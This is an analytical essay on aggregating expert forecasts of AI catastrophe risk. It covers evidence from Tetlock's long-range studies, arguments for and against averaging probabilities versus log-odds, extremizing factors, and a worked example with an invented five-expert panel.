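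Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other forecasters. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to nuclear declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb follows better-understood principles than the politics of secession.

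The study has severe limits as evidence about small probabilities. Forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and were instructed to answer zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. The outcomes were also few and related. The five nuclear declarations counted at 25 years came from only three countries, because both groups had forecast Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's tests also followed India's in 1998.

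A pooling method designed to combine separate pieces of information did best at horizons of 5 and 10 years, but plain averaging did slightly better at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues think disagreement about the distant future may be mostly noise. That possibility is another reason not to extremize long-range forecasts.

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which is closer to an AI catastrophe because there hasn't been one since 1945. The proliferation specialists put the probability of one within 10 years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better, but the lowest forecast always scores best when a catastrophe doesn't happen, whatever the true risk was.

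The two groups' forecasts converged at longer horizons. Specialists gave nuclear war a 29% chance within 50 years and 40% within 100, while the others gave 30% and 42%. Relying on the specialists would hardly have changed the long-range estimate, even if their record had shown skill at judging the risk of war.

### From slow progress to low risk estimates

Forecasters underestimated AI progress, so it is tempting to conclude that their estimates of AI risk are also too low. That conclusion needs four further premises:

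1. Forecasters still underestimate AI progress after seeing the recent results.
2. When benchmark scores rise faster than forecasters expect, dangerous capabilities also arrive sooner than they expect.
3. Earlier arrival makes a catastrophe before the deadline more likely.
4. Forecasters don't overestimate the danger from such systems by enough to cancel the effect.

The 2026 panel results support the first premise, but the median forecasts for several benchmarks in the 2025 survey do not. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. Applying a correction based on 2022 forecasts to their current answers could adjust for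 errors they have already taken into account.

Evidence on the second premise is mixed. Benchmark problems are tidier than real work, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can cause harm. But the AI Digest's participants also underestimated OpenAI's rating for weapons, which is much more closely related to catastrophe than a mathematics score is.

A 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project casts doubt on how much the third premise matters for sceptics. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% in the worried group and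 90% among the sceptics.

If a sceptic's 0.12% came entirely from futures with such AI, raising the probability of those futures from 90% to 100% would raise the risk only to 0.13%. The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after such AI arrived. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Faster progress on benchmarks might persuade the sceptics to bring that date forward, but participants did not generally find near-term capabilities decisive. They expected the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

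Resolved forecasts provide almost no evidence on the fourth premise. A forecaster can expect AI to solve olympiad problems later than it actually does and still overestimate the chance that such a system would escape control.

Recalibrating the risk estimates directly on the benchmark results would mean accepting all four premises without checking them. Suppose an analyst multiplies the odds by 9.3, which raises the superforecasters' average of 9.7% for the four AI results to 50%. The same correction would raise their median probability of extinction caused by AI from 0.38% to 3.4%, roughly the AI experts' median, even though no forecasts about extinction had been tested.

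The case for raising risk estimates is stronger for people who say their estimate depends on the pace of progress. The 2026 panel's median risk estimates for 2100 were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Someone who accepted these medians and gave slow progress an 80% chance and rapid progress 20% would have an overall estimate of 3.6%. If the recent results persuaded them that the two were equally likely, their estimate would rise to 6%. If a survey asks separately for the probability of each pace and the risk under each, an analyst can update the probability of rapid progress without applying a correction learned from benchmarks to the risk estimates.

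## Choosing a pooling rule, with one panel corrected from start to finish

Two analysts who apply the same corrections to a panel's answers can still publish very different risk estimates if one averages the probabilities and the other averages the log-odds. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds) gives 3.2%. The gap widens as answers spread out, and answers about AI catastrophe often differ by a factor of a hundred. The better rule depends largely on why the experts disagree, which analysts can't tell from the numbers alone.

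### The case for averaging log-odds

Jaime Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* recommends averaging log-odds by default, partly because this rule responds to differences among very small forecasts, which barely affect the mean.

The geometric mean of odds also gives the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose two experts say 1% and 20%, and both agree that a new laboratory result triples the odds. The geometric mean of odds gives 13.1% in either order. The mean of the probabilities gives 22.9% if the experts update first and 26.0% if the analyst pools first. Statisticians call getting the same answer in either order external Bayesianity, and the geometric mean of odds is the only rule that has this property while treating all experts alike.

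The property applies only to evidence whose strength the experts agree on. If one expert had predicted the laboratory result and the other had thought it nearly impossible, the analyst should now trust the first expert more, but an equally weighted average of log-odds still gives them equal weight.

Sevilla also compared the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives average logarithmic penalties, so lower is better.

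| Pooling rule | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.370 |

The geometric mean of odds did best in both columns, but giving recent forecasts more weight helped every rule more than switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds did. The geometric mean's advantage may come partly from correcting a bias. Metaculus forecasters have tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, and for unlikely events the geometric mean of odds is usually lower than the mean.

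The range of the forecasts matters too. In a 1978 experiment, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and the two rules performed about equally well. But the probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules seldom differ by much. The Metaculus forecasts ran from 1% to 99%, so they provide no direct evidence about pooling 0.1% with 20%.

### The case for averaging probabilities

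The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that averaging log-odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. One expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, another gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. Averaging their log-odds gives each event 32.5%, and the three figures sum to 97.5%. Averaging their probabilities gives each event a third, which sums to 100%.

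An analyst can rescale the three figures so that they sum to 100%. But this raises the probability of A from 32.5% to 33.3% because the survey also asked about B and C, even though the experts' views of A are the same. Means don't need rescaling, because they are coherent whenever every expert's answers are.

The mean is also exactly right when an analyst believes that one of two experts has the correct probability, has no idea which, and thinks the other's forecast adds no information. If the experts say 1% and 10%, the analyst gives each figure a 50% chance of being correct, so the overall risk is 5.5%.

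For a single yes-or-no question, averaging log-odds is the better rule if experts differ only through random noise in their log-odds that is as likely to be positive as negative, because the noise cancels. The post therefore goes too far when it claims that averaging log-odds is never correct under any conditions.

A commenter on the post simulated another case, where several experts check the same developing story at different times. Nobody knows who checked last, but forecasts near 0% or 100% tend to come from people who checked later and so know more. Averaging log-odds gives those forecasts more influence, and in the simulations it usually beat averaging probabilities. Extremizing would make no sense there, because the best-informed expert already knows everything the others do.

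Part of the dispute is about which errors matter. Suppose two experts say 1% and 50%. Their mean, 25.5%, gets a Brier score 0.06 better than the average of the experts' scores, whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean of their odds, which gives 9.1%, gets a logarithmic penalty 0.26 lower than the average of theirs, again whatever happens. No other forecast guarantees as large an improvement on the same score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) calls matching the rule to the score in this way quasi-arithmetic pooling. Someone who thinks that confusing 0.1% with 1% is a serious error therefore has a reason to use the geometric mean of odds.

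### One answer near zero

Log-odds have no lower limit, so a single careless answer can lower their average by any amount. Probabilities can't go below zero, so lowering one expert's answer in a panel of five reduces the mean probability by at most a fifth of that expert's original answer. Whether this limit is useful depends on what the low answer means.

Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million, which is much closer to the truth. Now suppose the question is whether a person will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in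 10. Both pooling rules give the same results as before, but now the mean is closer to the truth because the tenth person is right.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also points out that a very small probability need not come from strong evidence. An expert who knows nothing about a coin gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a chance of about one in a million. Giving one sequence a 10% chance is a far more surprising claim. Someone who says 0.001% for an AI catastrophe may have good evidence that it won't happen, or may just think it is one of a great many possible futures.

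The consequences of being wrong are a separate consideration. Suppose one surveyor puts the chance that a house will collapse tonight at 50%, and another puts it at 1 in 10 trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 3 million, low enough that sleeping there seems safe, but most people would leave because there is a real possibility that the worried surveyor is right.

### Froolow's 1.6%

The pooling rule made a large difference to an estimate by Froolow, a forum writer with a background in health economics. Froolow entered the estimate in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if human-level AI is built. The fund had given 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its plans substantially. Froolow put the chance of a catastrophe caused by such an AI escaping human control at 1.6%.

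Froolow asked 42 readers of three online forums for the probability of each step in an adapted version of Carlsmith's argument. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. One low answer can make a product tiny, and high answers to other steps can't offset it because no probability can exceed 100%. The geometric mean of the products' odds gave the 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean of the products was about 9.6%.

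A commenter objected that the mean is the right summary if the products describe worlds we might be living in. Suppose a player wins a bet only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances. The player's chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, or 25% overall. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the player gains $5 on average, but someone who relied on the 9% would turn the bet down.

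Froolow replied that it was reasonable to pool the products as forecasts because they came from people's forecasts, and that any single average hides the spread, which was the essay's main subject. The objection seems stronger to the extent that Froolow describes the products as possible worlds with different risks, because the overall probability of catastrophe is then the weighted mean of those risks. But it is also hard to treat the products as opinions, because each one combines answers from up to six people and may not match what any of them believes.

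Another commenter illustrated that difficulty with two invented respondents. Aida gives each of six steps 10%, which multiplies to one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, which multiplies to 94%. The mean of these two products is 47%. If a computer instead mixes their answers, drawing one at random for each step, the average product is only 2.6%, because it rarely draws Bjorn's answer all six times. Mixing assumes that a person who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next.

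Froolow later calculated the figures without mixing.

| How the steps were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable because some respondents skipped questions. Even so, mixing lowered the results by less than half, while the choice of pooling rule changed them by a factor of six to eight. The same 42 people's answers can support either a figure well below the fund's 3% or one slightly above its original 15%.

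Froolow changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99% but left other extreme answers alone, so a respondent who said 99.9% counted as more certain than one who said 100%.

### A guarantee for extremizing

Analysts who extremize usually estimate the slope from resolved questions. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, instead derived an amount of extremizing from theory. They imagine an analyst who knows each expert's estimate but not how the experts' evidence overlaps. The analyst commits to a rule, and an adversary then chooses the evidence that makes the rule perform worst.

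Neyman and Roughgarden score a rule by how much it improves on the prior, the estimate everyone would give before seeing any evidence. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the rule does as well as someone who saw all the experts' evidence.

Without some restriction on the adversary, no rule can guarantee more than 0. Suppose two experts each see a separate coin toss, and the event happens if the tosses differ. Each expert can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming that evidence has diminishing returns. More exactly, if two groups of experts both learn the same extra piece of evidence, each group must become at least as good at predicting what the other believes as it was before. They call this condition projective substitutes.

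For five experts, the guarantees are:

| Method | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|
| Pick one expert at random | 0.200 |
| Take the mean | 0.336 |
| Best possible without knowing the prior | At most 0.360 |
| Take the mean and move it away from a known prior | 0.412 |

So an analyst who doesn't know the prior can hardly improve on the mean, while one who does can gain by extremizing. The extremized estimate is:

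prior + d × (mean − prior)

For k experts, the recommended factor is:

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

This gives 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches 1.73 as the panel grows.

For example, suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two people each see a different toss, and both see heads. Each estimates the coin's chance of heads at 67%, but someone who saw both tosses would estimate 75%. Multiplying the 67% estimate's distance from the prior of 50% by 1.5 gives 75%.

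The recommended factor is a compromise between cases that call for very different factors. In one of Neyman and Roughgarden's examples, the right factor for five experts is 5 if their evidence is independent and 1 if they all saw the same evidence.

Several assumptions limit how far this result applies to AI risk. The experts in the model draw the right conclusion from their evidence, so the factor corrects for information lost in averaging but not for subadditivity or noise. The proof also concerns estimates of quantities, judged by squared error, which hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%. Finally, the analyst has to know the prior.

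Sevilla nevertheless applied the factor to the average log-odds on the Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight. Moving the average away from 50% reduced the logarithmic penalty from 0.370 to 0.351. Moving the average away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved yes, reduced the penalty to 0.340, although nobody could have known that exact share in advance. Fitting the factor to the same questions gave 1.55, which produced a penalty of 0.350 when the average was moved away from 50%, so the theoretical factor did about as well without fitting.

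Neyman told Sevilla that it was unclear what the prior should be when forecasters judge many different events, and that analysts should choose the extremizing factor from data. He also suspects they should extremize less when the forecasts are close together, because the experts then probably have more information in common.

### Five invented experts

The following panel is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of the real risk. Five experts each give the probability, by some fixed date, of a catastrophe caused by AI, of a catastrophe with another cause, and of any catastrophe. The question defines the first two so that they can't both happen and together cover every catastrophe, so each expert's first two probabilities should sum to the third.

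| Expert | AI-caused | Other cause | Any cause | AI-caused after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0.67% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 8% | 4.33% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 15% | 8.33% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 25% | 18.33% |
| E | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 0.07% |

All five experts' forecasts are subadditive. Expert D, for example, gives the two kinds of catastrophe a total of 30% but any catastrophe only 25%. Least-squares repair lowers D's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by a third of that 5-point excess, to 18.33%.

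| AI-caused catastrophe | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 7.2% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| After repair | 6.3% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

Repair lowers the pooled risk by between an eighth and a fifth, depending on the pooling rule. A different repair, which scales each expert's two parts down to fit their answer for any catastrophe, would give similar results here, with a mean of 5.8% and a geometric mean of odds of 2.1%. An analyst who trusted the answers about the parts would keep the unrepaired figures.

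The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds matters much more, changing the repaired figure about threefold. It also affects whether the pooled answers are coherent. Each expert's repaired answers add up, and the mean preserves this apart from rounding, giving 6.3% for AI, 4.7% for other causes and 11.1% for any cause. The geometric mean of odds gives 2.1%, 3.5% and 6.6%, so the figures for AI and other causes sum to one percentage point less than the figure for any cause.

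An analyst who prefers log-odds can fix this by pooling three outcomes together: an AI-caused catastrophe, a catastrophe with another cause, and no catastrophe. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the three means to sum to 100%. This gives 2.1% for AI, 3.7% for other causes and 5.8% for any cause. The figure for AI barely changes in this panel, but in general it would depend on how the survey divided the alternatives.

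### How much depends on single experts

Expert E's answer strongly affects the geometric mean of odds but barely affects the mean. The table shows how the unrepaired figures would have changed if E had answered differently.

| E's answer for AI | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4% | 5% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 7.2% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% | 7.2% | 5% | 0.7% |
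| 0% | 7.2% | 5% | 0% |

With five experts, every tenfold drop in one expert's answer divides the pooled odds by about 1.6. If E had said 0%, replacing that answer with 0.5% would give a pooled risk of 3.6%, and replacing it with 0.001% would give 1.1%.

The mean is most sensitive to expert D, who contributes more than half of the total. Without D, it would fall from 7.2% to 4.0%. The median is the middle expert's answer, so if B had said 2% instead of 5%, it would have dropped to 2%. Every rule relies on individuals in a panel this small. Before choosing a rule, the analyst should ask D and E for their reasons and check that E meant 0.1%, not 10%.

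### Adding a slope

Suppose the analyst now considers recalibrating the repaired answers. There are no outcomes for estimating a slope on this question. Forecasts in tournaments on political events often scored better with slopes above 1, while some economists' forecasts would have scored better with slopes below 1, so the analyst tries 1.5 and 0.7. Both slopes leave an answer of 50% unchanged.

| Pooling method | Slope 0.7 | No slope | Slope 1.5 |
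|---|---|---|---|
| Correct each answer, then take the mean | 11.1% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Take the mean, then correct it | 13.2% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| Median, in either order | 10.3% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, in either order | 6.3% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The geometric mean of odds differs about twentyfold between the two slopes. An analyst who uses the mean instead also has to decide whether to correct the answers before or after averaging them. The order doesn't affect the geometric mean of odds, but it does affect the mean. With a slope of 1.5, correcting each answer first gives 2.7%, most of which comes from expert D, whose corrected answer is still 9.6%. Averaging first gives 1.7%.

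For this panel, an unverified slope can change the result more than everything else the analyst does. The slope has such a large effect because the pooled probability is small. If it had been 20%, the same two slopes would have given 27% and 11%. Repair would matter more if the experts' answers were more inconsistent, and the pooling rule would matter less if the experts were closer together.

Neyman and Roughgarden's factor requires the analyst to choose a prior instead of a slope, so the problem remains. For five experts the factor is 1.53, which turns the repaired mean of 6.3% into 9.2% if the prior was 1%, 4.4% if it was 10%, and an impossible −17% if it was 50%. Sevilla's log-odds version can't produce a negative probability, but it still turns the repaired 2.1% into 3.0%, 0.9% or 0.3% for the same three priors. The analyst could ask the experts what probability they started from, but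 their answers might differ as much as their forecasts do.

### What to publish

A report on this panel should include each expert's original answers to all three questions, anonymized and grouped by expert. Readers could then repeat the correction, try another pooling rule and see how much the result depends on D and E, which they couldn't do from a published median of 5% alone. The report should also give the exact wording of the questions and state what value replaced any answer of 0% or 100%.

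The report should then show what each correction does, in the order the analyst applied them. With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled forecast is 2.6% before repair and 2.1% after it. Applying a slope of 1.5 then gives 0.3%, and a slope of 0.7 gives 6.3%. If the analyst recommends a slope, the report should name the questions used to estimate it and explain why people would make the same error about an AI catastrophe. Without such a reason, the report should give the figure with no slope first and show the others as a test of how much the answer could change.

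Ideally, the analyst chooses the main pooling rule before seeing the answers. Otherwise they can too easily favor whichever rule produces the risk they expected. The choice should depend on the panel's purpose and the likely reasons for disagreement. If the analyst thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which, the mean is appropriate. If the experts share most of their evidence and differ mainly through random error in their log-odds, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. The report should also give the result under the other rule.

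For this panel, a reasonable summary would be 2.1% to 6.3% after repair, depending on the pooling rule, and 0.3% to 13% once the two trial slopes are included. These ranges show how much the result varies across the methods tried. They are not confidence intervals, and the true risk could lie outside both, for instance if all five experts had made the same mistake.

Even a wide range of estimates can be enough to settle a decision. A safeguard worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.1% is justified under every method in the table. One worth its cost only above 3% is justified under the corrected mean but not under the corrected geometric mean of odds, so an official considering it needs to know which rule the analyst used.
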